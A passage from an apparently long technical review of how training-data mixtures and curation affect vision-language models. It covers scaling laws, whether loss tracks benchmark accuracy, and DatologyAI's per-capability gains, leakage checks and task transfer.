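Khandelwal and colleagues tested their law on three runs that they had left out of the fit. The errors in predicted loss were:

| Held-out run | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion parameters from scratch, 200 billion tokens, 92.5% text | +2.5% | −0.1% | −2.1% |
| 8.3 billion parameters, text-only model trained further on 20% text | −6.7% | +0.1% | −0.1% |
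| 8.3 billion parameters, text-only model trained further on 80% text | −1.0% | +1.7% | −0.1% |

The 6.7% error in the text prediction matters most for VLMs, because the run resembles ordinary VLM training, where a finished language model is trained further on mostly multimodal data. The text loss jumped when the mixture changed, and 10 billion text tokens were too few to bring it back down. Khandelwal and colleagues expect that longer training would close the gap. The DCVLM-Baseline mixture is only 15% plain text, so the law would probably predict too low a text loss for similar recipes. The image prediction for the same run was almost exact.

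Predicted and observed losses have a correlation of 0.999 across the nine predictions, but guessing the average loss for each modality would give about 0.997. This is because losses differ widely between modalities, at about 2.6 for text, 5.2 for audio and 6.4 for images.

A stricter test compares the error with the part of the loss that training can still remove. For the 12.6-billion-parameter model, the text error was 0.061, which is 12% of the removable text loss. Doubling the tokens lowered the loss by about the same amount in the earlier worked example for an 8-billion-parameter text model. A law with errors of this size can separate good mixtures from bad ones, but it can't rank two similar mixtures.

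The transfer terms are the least well-supported part of the formula. Removing them left the average error on the fitted runs unchanged, although the worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. Removing repetition raised the average error by 49%, and removing capacity sharing raised it by 38%. Capacity sharing and transfer both grow with the share of other data, so the fit can attribute the same harm to either. It separates them mainly by how the harm changes with model size.

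Some coefficients change a lot when models are left out of the fit. The effect of images on text was −0.558 in the full fit but ranged from −0.04 to −0.58 in fits without the larger models. The effect of audio on text was +0.146 in the full fit but 0.009 ± 0.366 when Khandelwal and colleagues left out one model size at a time, so they treat audio as having no clear effect on text or images. The estimates of how much images harm audio and how much text harms images were stable.

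They also work out a mixture for a hypothetical model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, that should do equally well on all three modalities. The law recommends 9.7 of the 15 trillion available text tokens, 2.6 passes over 1 trillion image tokens and 5.3 passes over 500 billion audio tokens. This seems at odds with their advice that more than two passes are rarely worth the compute. The reason is probably that repeating audio also raises its share of the mixture, which reduces its large capacity penalty in the formula. Whether repeated audio really protects capacity is untested. The example also uses 100 times as many tokens as any run used to fit the law.

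Khandelwal and colleagues present their work as a way to fit laws for particular settings, and say the coefficients probably depend on the tokenisers, architecture, training objective and data quality. The formula also treats all image data as one modality, so VLM developers can't use it to compare captions with instruction data, which was the main choice in DCVLM.

### Choosing a mixture for a named target

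Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, allow any division of the training data into domains, such as captions, interleaved documents and plain text. The target is the loss on a domain of the developer's choice, which need not be in the training mixture. Their additive law is

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

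Here $h_i$ is the share of domain $i$, $C_i$ measures how much that domain helps the target, and $\gamma_i$ controls how fast the benefit of a larger share tails off. The mixture term doesn't change with model size or training length, so under this law the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. The law therefore can't reproduce how DCVLM's ranking of mixtures changed as scale increased.

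Their joint law can, because it lets $A$ and $B$ depend on the shares too:

$$A_h = \Big(\sum_i C_i^A h_i\Big)^{\gamma^A}, \qquad B_h = \Big(\sum_i C_i^B h_i\Big)^{\gamma^B}$$

At a fixed model size, this is the pair of crossing curves from the earlier discussion of small trials, but here $B$ can also be computed for a mixture nobody has tried.

The developer trains small models on a range of mixtures, records the target loss, fits the law to the results, and searches for the shares with the lowest predicted loss at the planned size and budget. The search raises the share of any domain that would cut the predicted loss more than the others, lowers the rest so that the shares still sum to one, and repeats until the predicted loss stops falling. With several targets, it minimises the sum of their predicted losses, optionally weighted by importance.

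For native multimodal models, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues fitted the laws on models of 106 million to 932 million parameters and tested them at 2.3 billion and 8 billion. The average error was under 1% for captions, interleaved documents and plain text. Models trained on the mixtures the laws recommended reached a lower average loss than models trained on equal shares, random mixtures or the mixtures from earlier papers. The additive law did about as well as the joint one in this study, perhaps because every fitted run had at least 20 billion tokens, which made the range of training lengths narrower than DCVLM's.

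Each small run takes little compute, but together they took about 3.7 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly as much as five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues found that about 10 mixtures are enough for three or four domains and about 20 for six or eight. Training ten mixtures at each size, instead of the thirty or so they trained, would reduce the total to about one and a half such runs, which is still a lot of compute for a team that plans only one large run.

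The method also assumes unlimited fresh data in every domain. It could recommend a share of hand-written chart questions so large that a team would have to repeat each question ten times. Including Khandelwal and colleagues' repetition factor in the token term could correct this, but each domain would then need its own measured value of $R$.

### How the mixture changes the best model size

The mixture can also change how a team should divide extra compute between parameters and tokens. At each level of compute, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of models of different sizes and took the size at its lowest point as the best. They then tracked how that size grew with compute. For text, the best size grew as about the 0.65 power of compute at every mixture, but for multimodal data the exponent fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as the ratio of multimodal to text tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

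With ten times the compute, the model should be 4.9 times as large and train on twice the tokens at the lower ratio. At the higher ratio, it should be 4.2 times as large and train on 2.4 times the tokens. Wu and colleagues call the shift modest. Shukor, Fini and colleagues found a similar shift when they fitted four mixtures separately. Their exponent was 0.58 when captions made up 20% of the data and 0.53 when they made up 45%. Both results suggest putting slightly more of any extra compute into tokens when the mixture has more image data.

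The differences between studies are much larger than the differences between mixtures:

| Study | Loss measured on image data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Language Modeling*, standard model | Removing noise from images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| *Beyond Language Modeling*, mixture of experts | Removing noise from images | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Predicting image and caption tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 |
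| Shukor, Fini and colleagues | Predicting caption text | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Wu and colleagues | Predicting text in multimodal data | 0.62–0.69 | 0.31–0.38 |

For ten times the compute, the studies recommend making the model 2.3 to 4.9 times as large. Minimising loss on text tokens calls for larger models, while minimising loss on images calls for more training tokens, which is consistent with other findings that language modelling needs many parameters. The studies also count parameters differently, and Khandelwal and colleagues include inactive experts. A VLM developer would need to check any of these exponents on their own model before using it.

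How the best mixture changes with model size is also unsettled. *Beyond Language Modeling* projects from its exponents that the best ratio of image to text data is 14 times as high for a 100-billion-parameter model as for a 1-billion-parameter model. The joint law of Shukor, Bethune and colleagues implies instead that larger models rely more on text. The joint law is probably the better guide for a VLM, because its losses are all on text tokens, while the projection concerns generating images.

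### Does lower loss mean better answers?

All of these laws predict loss, and a small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability. Suppose one token in 200 is a word the model has to read from a picture, and better data raise the probability it assigns to the right word from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.011. If the average loss was 2.4, that is a drop of less than 0.5%, well below the 2.5% text error in the test of the 12.6-billion-parameter model. Yet accuracy on questions about such words could rise by up to 80 percentage points.

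Shukor, Fini and colleagues give the most direct evidence that loss and accuracy rank multimodal models in the same order. They tuned three architectures of the same size on a set of instructions, and the ranking by average accuracy (46.8, 47.6 and 48.2) matched the ranking by validation loss. This is weak evidence because there were only three models, their scores were within 1.4 percentage points, and they differed in architecture rather than data. The architecture with the best average also had the lowest score on one of the two captioning tests. Shukor, Fini and colleagues conclude that the link between loss and task performance remains unclear.

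The benchmark results from Wu and colleagues show how uneven the link can be. When they raised the multimodal data from 25 to 75 billion tokens, their largest model's average score on 23 image benchmarks rose from 33.1 to 37.5. Four benchmarks supplied two thirds of that gain. The text-reading benchmark TextVQA rose from 13.9 to 39.7, while three of the others fell. (The longer run used 18% more compute, so this is not a matched comparison.)

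Scores also jump while the loss changes smoothly. In the run with the most multimodal data, accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 53.7 to 62.8 between the last two checkpoints, and HallusionBench rose from 42.8 to 48.8 and fell back to 43.9 over the last three. Changing the prompt had an even larger effect. The same finished model scored 18.5 on ScienceQA with no examples in the prompt and 57.2 with three. A law that predicts only loss can't account for the evaluator's choice of prompt.

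Noise like this can also produce false findings about transfer. Wu and colleagues report that image data improve spatial reasoning in pure text. On the full text version of the SpatialEval benchmark, their largest model scored 41.4 with the most multimodal data and 36.0 without any. But the text-only model had scored 40.3 at its previous checkpoint, so most of the gap appeared in the last tenth of its training. Across the six model sizes, the gap ranges from −0.3 to 9.1 points, with no steady trend. The effect may well be real, since it is positive at five of the six sizes, but its size is very uncertain.

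Which loss to minimise seems to matter more than the precision of the scaling law. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter text models on 150 billion tokens each. For the first, they chose the mixture that minimised the average predicted loss over the seven training domains. For the second, they minimised the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality instructions and answers that was not in the training mixture. The third used equal shares of the domains, and the fourth used the dataset's natural proportions.

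| Mixture | Median of a broad set of tasks | MMLU (exam questions) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 67 | 40 |
| Lowest average loss on training domains | 56 | 32 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal shares | 53 | 30 | 46 | 40 |
| Natural proportions | 52 | 25 | 51 | 43 |

Both predicted mixtures beat the simple ones on the broad median, so a law fitted to loss led to better answers. The model aimed at OpenHermes was more accurate than the one with the lowest loss on its training domains, presumably because OpenHermes looked more like the tests. On five other benchmarks the four models were within two points of each other, and on ARC-Challenge the model trained on the natural proportions scored highest.

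For a VLM, the equivalent target would be the loss on answers to held-out questions like those the model will face, such as questions about receipts, averaged over the answer tokens only. Before trusting the fitted law, a team could measure both accuracy and loss on its ten or so small mixtures. If the two rank the mixtures differently, predicting the same loss more accurately won't help, and the team needs a different target.

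## Are the gains general or tied to particular tasks?

In May 2026, DatologyAI reported that better pretraining data raised the average score of a 2-billion-parameter VLM over nine visual capabilities by 11.3 pp, with the model, recipe and token budget unchanged. All nine improved, but grounding rose by 57.1 pp, which accounts for more than half of the average gain, while the score for general questions about images rose by 1.6 pp. Some tasks that the company had not designed its data for also improved a lot, most of them about where things are in a scene.

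### Telling a general gain from a specific one

A gain is general if it is fairly even across most tasks, extends to tasks that nobody considered when choosing the data, and comes without large losses elsewhere. It is task-specific if it comes mostly from a few tasks, usually ones that resemble the new data. A result can meet only some of the conditions for a general gain, so each needs a separate check.

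Comparing the mean gain with the median is a quick way to check whether a few tasks account for most of the improvement. If one task in nine improves by 45 pp and the other eight don't change, the mean gain is 5 pp and the median is zero. It is harder to check whether gains extend to tasks the curators didn't plan for, because outsiders have to rely on the curators' account of their plans. Losses on some tasks are easy to miss because gains on others offset them in the average, as happened with DCVLM-Baseline's deficit on OCR and charts.

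A task-specific gain can still be more valuable than a general one. A company that needs a model to locate faults in photographs of circuit boards would be satisfied with a 57 pp gain on grounding even if no other task improved. But anyone who reads 11.3 pp as a general improvement will overestimate the gain on most other tasks.

### Where DatologyAI's 11.3 points come from

*20/20 Vision Language Models* compares two training sets on the same model, which joins a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model to SigLIP2, an image encoder with about 400 million parameters. The baseline set is the single-image part of MAmmoTH-VL, about 10 million examples collected from open instruction datasets. It covers photographs, documents, charts, mathematics, captions and referring expressions (phrases that pick out one object, such as "the man on the left"). Open models had rewritten many of the answers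 as longer, step-by-step ones. DatologyAI trained on 25 billion tokens of each set, with three random seeds per set.

DatologyAI made the curated set from the same corpus by deduplicating, filtering and rebalancing it and adding synthetic data. It tuned the filters to keep rare but useful examples and moved the mixture towards a target distribution. Some of the synthetic data broadens coverage, and some serves "selected capability families". The paper describes this process only in general terms, without the filter thresholds, the final mixture, the amount of synthetic data or the names of those families, so outsiders can't rebuild the dataset.

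DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the paper's results. It chose the baseline corpus and the tests, and it wrote one of the two test suites, DatBench. But it published the score on every benchmark, along with the variation between seeds, so anyone can recompute the averages.

| DatBench capability | Baseline | Curated | Gain (pp) | Share of the total gain | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
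|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 18.3 | 75.4 | +57.1 | 56% | 70% |
| Charts | 39.8 | 51.7 | +11.9 | 12% | 20% |
| Documents | 39.5 | 49.1 | +9.6 | 9% | 16% |
| Text in scenes | 61.1 | 67.8 | +6.7 | 7% | 17% |
| Diagrams and tables | 36.2 | 42.4 | +6.2 | 6% | 10% |
| Spatial reasoning | 41.0 | 45.3 | +4.3 | 4% | 7% |
| Counting | 80.0 | 82.5 | +2.5 | 2% | 13% |
| Mathematics and logic | 16.8 | 19.1 | +2.3 | 2% | 3% |
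| General questions | 55.9 | 57.5 | +1.6 | 2% | 4% |
| **Average** | **43.2** | **54.5** | **+11.3** | | |

The nine gains total 102.2 points, and grounding accounts for 57.1 of them. Without grounding, the average gain is 5.6 pp, and the median of all nine is 6.2 pp. Charts, documents and scene text account for nearly two thirds of the remaining points. The last column adjusts for how much room the baseline had left to improve, which matters for counting because the baseline already scored 80 there. Counting ranks higher on this measure, but grounding is still far ahead, and mathematics and general questions are still at the bottom.

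A 57-point jump could come from the scoring method, so DatologyAI also scored three grounding benchmarks in several ways. The centre of the predicted box fell inside the correct region 69.7% of the time for the baseline and 91.0% for the curated model. The hit rate rose from 41.0% to 80.3% at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and from 14.6% to 70.0% at 0.7. The company concludes that the capability is real, which seems right.

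The baseline already pointed at the right place in about 70% of cases, but only about a fifth of those predictions were tight enough for the strictest threshold, against more than three quarters of the curated model's. Much of the gain therefore comes from drawing the box accurately, which a model can learn only from examples with accurate boxes. MAmmoTH-VL probably has too few of them. The baseline's grounding score had a standard deviation of 14.2 points over three seeds, which gives its mean a standard error of about 8 points, so the true gain could easily be 50 or 65 points.

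Several of the paper's other main results also depend on grounding. The curated model beats InternVL3.5-2B, an open model that trained on about 15 times as many multimodal tokens, by 9.9 pp on 20 public benchmarks. The lead is only 1.1 pp on the 16 benchmarks that don't test grounding. On the four that do, InternVL3.5-2B scores only 11 to 27.

DatologyAI also reports that curation made training more repeatable, with the average standard deviation between seeds falling by 67%, from 2.47 to 0.82 pp. When grounding is excluded, the drop is 28%, from about 1.0 to 0.7 pp. More stable training on grounding is useful, but the effect on the other capabilities is modest, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

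The same thing happens when the company changes the context length, the maximum number of tokens in one training sequence. The DatBench gain looks stable, at 11.3 pp for 4,096 tokens, 8.6 pp for 8,192 and 10.3 pp for 16,384. On the eight capabilities other than grounding, the gains at those lengths were 5.6, 3.1 and 3.9 pp. The gain on charts fell from 11.9 pp at 4,096 tokens to 0.6 pp at 8,192.

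The curated model also scored slightly lower than the baseline on some benchmarks at the longer lengths. At 8,192 tokens it scored 2.5 pp lower on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with figures, and 1.2 pp lower on ChartQA. At 16,384 tokens it scored 2.2 pp lower on a brand-recognition test. None of these drops is convincing on its own, since the curated models had only two seeds at these lengths, but the finding that no benchmark got worse holds only for the default setting.

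It is still a little surprising that no task got worse at that setting, because the token budget was fixed and the added grounding data must have displaced other data. The most likely explanation is that the original corpus's many duplicates could be removed with almost no harm to performance, which made room for the grounding data. A corpus with little repetition would not have the same room.

### Tasks that the data were not designed for

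DatologyAI divides its 20 public benchmarks into 11 whose task formats informed the synthetic data or the mixture and 9 whose formats did not. The 11 targeted benchmarks gained 15.4 pp on average. All nine others improved as well:

| Benchmark outside the targets | What it tests | Baseline | Curated | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench-3D | Depth and distance | 55.8 | 76.3 | +20.5 |
| CVBench-2D | Position and number of objects | 47.2 | 65.2 | +18.0 |
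| 3DSRBench | Spatial relations in three dimensions | 32.9 | 45.9 | +13.0 |
| Brand identification | Brands in product photographs | 31.5 | 36.7 | +5.2 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in scenes and documents | 66.9 | 70.6 | +3.7 |
| BLINK | Visual perception, often across images | 41.7 | 44.8 | +3.1 |
| CAPability | Captioning | 60.9 | 61.7 | +0.8 |
| MMBench | General multiple-choice questions | 69.7 | 70.3 | +0.6 |
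| DetailCaps | Detailed captioning | 63.1 | 63.5 | +0.4 |
| **Average** | | **52.2** | **59.4** | **+7.2** |

This is the paper's best evidence that the gains are general, and it is stronger than what most data studies offer. But the three spatial benchmarks account for 79% of the total gain, and the other six improved by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The gain on MMBench is smaller than the baseline's variation across seeds.

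DatologyAI classes a benchmark as untargeted if its format did not shape the curation, even when a targeted benchmark tests the same skill. OCRBench, for example, counts as untargeted, although TextVQA and DocVQA, which also test reading, are targets. The untargeted spatial benchmarks are similar to another target, RealWorldQA, which asks about positions and distances in everyday photographs and which DatBench files under spatial reasoning. The average gain on the other five untargeted benchmarks was 2.0 pp.

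DatBench is even less of an independent test, since its sources include all 11 targeted benchmarks. Eight of its nine capabilities contain at least one of them. The ninth, general questions, draws on MMBench, the exam-style MMMU-Pro and VQA-v2, and it gained the least. We would expect this pattern if the gains were task-specific, but it rests on only one capability, and general questions may be hard to improve for other reasons.

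The spatial gains may be transfer from grounding to spatial reasoning, if learning to draw boxes taught the model where objects are. They may also come from spatial examples that the pipeline added directly, since RealWorldQA was one of the formats that informed it. DatologyAI reports results only for the whole pipeline, so the published runs can't separate the two effects. Training on the same curated set without the grounding data would show how much of the spatial gain depends on that data.

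BLINK is the strictest test of whether the gains are general, because many of its questions need several images and all the training examples had one. Overall accuracy rose 3.1 pp, and every curated seed beat every baseline seed. The largest gain, from 59.1% to 77.4%, was on relative depth, which needs only one image because it asks which of two marked points in a photograph is nearer. Some skill did carry over from one image to two. Accuracy on visual correspondence, which asks which of four points in a second photograph matches a point in the first, rose from 27.1%, barely above guessing, to 39.0%. If BLINK's 14 categories counted equally, the other 12 would have gained only about 1 pp on average.

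The untargeted gains were also smaller at longer context lengths, averaging 7.2 pp at 4,096 tokens, 5.7 pp at 8,192 and 4.6 pp at 16,384. A developer with a different training setup would probably gain less than 7.2 pp.

DatologyAI also tested the models outside benchmarks. It had AI agents give them about 1,100 prompts, each about a single image, and staff checked by hand every claim that the paper makes from the results. On 67 recognition questions, such as naming a car's make from its badge, the curated model did better on 44 and worse on none. On 15 questions about something absent from the picture, it did better on 7 and worse on 4, a difference that chance could easily explain. The recognition result is strong evidence of a gain in ordinary use, although the agents chose the questions and the paper presents these as "selected wins".

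### What a benchmark average can hide

A small gain on general questions might mean that the model has hardly improved, or that the questions can't show an improvement. *DatBench* ran 27 models on every question without the image to find questions that don't need it. It discarded a free-form question if any model answered correctly, and set a higher limit for multiple-choice questions, where models can guess. This removed 72% of the general questions, though some were probably removed because of lucky guesses, since 27 models tried each one. The great majority of the general questions came from VQA-v2.

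Questions that can be answered without the image dilute gains in visual skill. If they make up 72% of a test and better vision doesn't affect them, a 10 pp improvement on the rest raises the overall score by only 2.8 pp. They also let a model's score rise when only its language ability has improved. Removing the image lowers scores by 60.2 pp on counting but only 13.0 pp on mathematics, so better visual training has little room to raise mathematics scores.

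Dilution doesn't explain the small general gain in the DatologyAI study, because the 1.6 pp was measured on DatBench after those questions were removed. DatBench also selects for questions that strong models get right and weak models get wrong, which widens the differences between models. The 27 models scored between about 65% and 80% on the original general benchmarks and between 10% and 65% on DatBench. If the same widening applies here, 1.6 pp on DatBench corresponds to less than half a point on the original scale, which fits the 0.6 pp on MMBench.

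A model may also answer without using the question, which removing the image does not test. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, tested reliance on the image and on the question across 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They replaced either the image or the question with one from another example, kept the answer options, and compared the scores with those from replacing both. The main results are majority votes of three Cambrian-1 models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

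With the right image and an unrelated question, the models scored 41 points above the random baseline on MMBench. With the right question and an unrelated image, they scored 35 points above it on AI2D, 26 on GQA (questions about everyday scenes) and about 12 on each of ChartQA and TextVQA. Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both inputs: MME, POPE, V* and a set built on COCO photographs. POPE and MME require both by design. They ask pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers about the same image, so a model that ignores either input can't get both right.

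A model can therefore score well on MMBench by choosing the option that best matches the picture. Training data that improve only this matching would raise the score without making the model better at following questions. Larger models did not solve the problem, since both their total MMBench score and the part they could reach from the image alone rose with size. Madaan and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen3-VL, so the result is not limited to the older Cambrian-1 models. However, all 23 benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the shortcuts should be weaker when the model has to write its own answer.

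Faulty questions also hide gains. DatBench took every question that all 27 models got wrong and had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, judge whether the question was sound, given the reference answer. It then removed 24% of MMMU-Pro and 42% of the spatial questions, the latter mostly because the image was too blurred or small to support an answer. A better model cannot score higher on such questions, so older spatial benchmarks may understate progress.

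Weighting works in the opposite direction in the DatologyAI study. Seven of its 20 equally weighted public benchmarks test grounding or spatial relations, and those seven supply 80% of the gain:

| Average over the public benchmarks | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| All 20, mean | +11.7 |
| All 20, median | +4.7 |
| 16 without grounding, mean | +6.2 |
| 13 without grounding or the three spatial benchmarks, mean | +3.6 |

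The right figure depends on the application. A team building a warehouse robot might reasonably use the top row, while 3.6 pp is closer to what matters for a team building a document reader. On the two targeted reading benchmarks, TextVQA and DocVQA, the gains were 4.7 and 4.6 pp.

DatologyAI also checked for benchmark leakage and removed suspected test material from both training sets, so the comparison is at least even-handed. An example counted as contaminated only if both its image and its text matched a test example. The images had to have a similarity of at least 0.95 according to DINOv2, a model that turns pictures into vectors. The text score was

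$$C = \frac{|\mathcal{N}(x_e)\cap\mathcal{N}(x_t)|}{|\mathcal{N}(x_e)|}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x_e)$ is the set of four-word sequences in the test question and its answer, and $\mathcal{N}(x_t)$ is the same for the training example. If a test item has 20 such sequences and 17 of them appear in the training example, $C$ is 0.85, above the usual threshold of 0.8. Using both conditions keeps stock questions such as "What is the title of this chart?", which appear beside thousands of unrelated charts. The procedure flagged 0.19% of the corpus as overlapping with at least one of 62 tests.

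This check is weakest on the benchmarks with the largest gains. Referring expressions are too short to match reliably, so for most grounding and spatial benchmarks DatologyAI compared only images and raised the similarity threshold to 0.995. An exact copy of a test photograph would exceed that threshold, but a cropped or recompressed copy might not. For the other benchmarks, DatologyAI deliberately kept training examples that reuse a test image with a different question. Wiedmann and colleagues, who matched on images alone, flagged about five times as large a share of FineVision as DatologyAI flagged of its corpus, although the corpora and test sets differ. Any leakage into the language model's own earlier training would affect both models equally. Leakage is unlikely to explain a 57-point gain, especially when the baseline came from the same corpus, but the smaller spatial gains deserve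 a stricter check.

### When training on one visual task changes another

A more direct way to study generality is to train a model on one task and test it on the others. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025) did this for 13 of BLINK's 14 tasks in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one task at a time, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest frozen. With four seeds for each combination of task and model size, this produced 156 fine-tuned models, each of which they tested on all 13 tasks.

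Their measure of transfer is the share of the remaining gap that training closes, as in the last column of the DatBench table above. For source task $i$ and target task $j$,

$$\mu_{i\to j} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } j \text{ after training on } i \;-\; \text{accuracy on } j \text{ before}}{U_j - \text{accuracy on } j \text{ before}}$$

where $U_j$ is the highest possible accuracy, normally set to 100%. Going from 40% to 50% gives 0.17, and going from 90% to 93% gives 0.30. Losses can be much larger than gains on this scale, since a fall from 98% to 94% gives −2. The positive and negative effects therefore have to be averaged separately.

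Sachdeva and colleagues score how much a source task helps by multiplying the average of its positive effects by $1 - e^{-p/N}$, where $p$ is the number of the $N$ target tasks that improved. The score therefore rises with both the average benefit and the share of tasks that improve. With 13 target tasks, an average benefit of 0.2 scores 0.126 if all of them improve and 0.041 if only 3 do.

Training on one task often helped others and sometimes harmed them. Semantic correspondence, which requires finding the matching part on two different objects, such as the ears of two dogs, helped other tasks most reliably at all three model sizes. Functional correspondence, which requires finding points with the same use on two different objects, reliably harmed other tasks in the two smaller models. Both tasks involve matching points between pictures, so similarity between tasks is an unreliable guide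 to whether training on one will help another. This is one more reason not to assume that DatologyAI's spatial gains came from its grounding data.

Tasks also differed in how much they gained from training on other tasks. Relative depth and visual similarity (judging which pictures look alike) improved readily at every model size, while forged-image detection tended to get worse. Low-level tasks, which include relative depth and visual correspondence, benefited most on average. DatologyAI singled out two BLINK categories for their large gains, and both are low-level tasks, so they may be among the tasks where transfer is easiest to find.

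Sachdeva and colleagues also tested their 3- and 7-billion-parameter models on questions about videos of indoor scenes. The best source task for these questions was relative reflectance, which asks which of two surfaces is darker, and the worst was forgery detection. They call this consistent with the image results, but different source tasks had been the most helpful and most harmful on BLINK. A source task's usefulness apparently depends on the target tasks, so no single list of helpful training data will suit every model.

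The study is a limited guide to pretraining mixtures because each model trained on one task alone, whereas training on a mixture covers all the tasks together and can keep the model from losing earlier skills. Mixtures can still cause interference, as Xie and colleagues found when adding OCR data lowered general scores. All the study's tasks are multiple-choice, and the training data used the same answer formats as the tests, so some of the positive transfer may come only from practice with those formats.

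Comparisons between released models are a poor substitute for such experiments. *DatBench* reports a correlation of −0.29 between grounding and document understanding across 26 models, and suggests that current training sets the two skills against each other. But four of the models, from the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-Omni families, score below 1% on grounding and between 63% and 71% on documents. Capable VLMs don't normally fail at grounding so completely, so these four probably write box coordinates in a format the scorer doesn't accept. The correlation recomputed from the scores of 16 of the models is −0.34 with these four included and +0.60 without them, so the apparent conflict probably comes from the scoring.

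*DatBench* also compares ordinary models with "thinking" versions that write out long reasoning before they answer. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL rises from 35.9 to 43.3 on mathematics in its thinking version, but falls from 57.2 to 27.0 on documents and from 54.4 to 26.0 on text in scenes. Training that favours reasoning may have weakened these skills, but some answers may also have reached the 4,096-token limit. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model also scores well below the 4-billion-parameter one on text in scenes, which reaches 77.9. Such large differences between similar models suggest that the scores depend on answer format as well as skill.

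Sachdeva and colleagues found that positive transfer extended across more tasks in a 32-billion-parameter model than in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The largest group of tasks in which training on any one helped all the others had nine tasks in the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with three or four in the smaller models. Harmful transfer did not shrink steadily with size, however, and the 32-billion-parameter model also had a group of four tasks that all harmed one another.

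## Do the gains shrink as the base model improves?

Better data helped DatologyAI's 4-billion-parameter model about as much as its 1-billion-parameter model, so the gain does not seem to shrink with model size, at least at these small sizes. There is less evidence on better pretrained models. It weakly suggests smaller gains, but it comes mostly from experiments that add only 10,000 training examples.

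A base model can be better because it has a larger language model, better pretraining, or longer training. These improvements leave the model with different things to learn from new data. A larger language model adds knowledge from text but hasn't been trained on any more images. A better pretrained VLM may already have learned what the new data contain. Longer training can exhaust what the model can learn from a limited set of good examples. Evidence about one kind of improvement therefore doesn't settle the question for the others.

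### Larger language models

DatologyAI repeated its matched comparison at three sizes. The image encoder, the recipe and the 25 billion tokens stayed the same, and only the Qwen3 language model grew, from 0.6 to 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. This isolates size, which DataComp-VLM's widening lead does not, since token budgets grew along with the models there. Average scores on the 20 public benchmarks in *20/20 Vision Language Models* were:

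| | 1B | 2B | 4B | Gain from 1B to 4B (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | 48.9 | 53.8 | 54.7 | +5.8 |
| Curated data | 61.9 | 65.5 | 68.7 | +6.8 |
| Gain from curation (pp) | +13.0 | +11.7 | +14.0 | |
| Share of remaining error removed | 25% | 25% | 31% | |

The share of the gap to 100% that curation closed (last row) holds steady and then rises. Increasing size also helped slightly more on the curated data, as it did in DataComp-VLM.

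Grounding accounts for much of this pattern. On the baseline data, the average score over the four public grounding benchmarks was 30.5 at 1 billion parameters, 31.2 at 2 billion and 23.9 at 4 billion. These scores vary a lot between seeds, so the drop at 4 billion may be chance, but a larger language model clearly did not improve grounding. On the curated data, the average rose from 62.5 at 1 billion to 69.6 at 4 billion. The gain on grounding grew from 32 to 46 percentage points, partly because the largest baseline scored so low.

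Recomputing the gains without grounding gives a less tidy result:

| Gain from curation (pp) | 1B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 public benchmarks | 13.0 | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| 16 public benchmarks without grounding | 8.3 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| DatBench, nine capabilities | 8.7 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| DatBench without grounding | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

As the base model gets larger, the gain from data curation shrinks on the public benchmarks and grows on DatBench. Most of the shrinkage comes from the two CVBench tests of spatial understanding, which gained about 30 pp each at 1 billion parameters and 16 to 18 pp each at 4 billion. That shrinkage is uncertain because one of the 1-billion-parameter baseline scores had a standard deviation of 11.2 points across seeds. On the other 14 benchmarks, the gains were 5.2, 4.3 and 4.4 pp, from the smallest model to the largest. The growth on DatBench is also uncertain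 because DatBench favours questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and a small model may be unable to answer such questions whatever data it trains on. In mathematics, for example, curation raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score from 13.1 to 14.1 and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 18.2 to 23.1.

The gain from curation outside grounding is therefore probably about constant over this range. The gain from a larger model is less certain. Going from 1 to 4 billion parameters added 9.0 pp on the 16 public benchmarks with the baseline data and 6.7 pp with the curated data, but on DatBench without grounding it added 8.6 pp with the baseline data and 10.5 pp with the curated data.

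DatologyAI also reports that its curated 1-billion-parameter model beat the baseline model four times its size, by 61.9 to 54.7 on the public benchmarks and 49.5 to 48.2 on DatBench. With grounding excluded, the larger baseline model leads by 0.7 pp on the public benchmarks and 3.9 pp on DatBench. On the remaining tasks, the curated data made up for nearly all of the effect of the fourfold size difference on the public benchmarks and a little over half of it on DatBench.

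Evidence from larger models is scarce. Xie and colleagues' 1.2 percentage-point lead at 32 billion parameters is close to their leads at 4 billion, though the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

### When a test has no room left

Curation raised scores on the public benchmark ChartQA by 6.3 pp at 1 billion parameters and 2.6 pp at 4 billion. On DatBench's chart questions, the gains were 12.3 and 12.6 pp. The models are the same and the skill is broadly the same, but the baselines were already at 72.4 and 81.4 on ChartQA, compared with 32.6 and 45.2 on DatBench.

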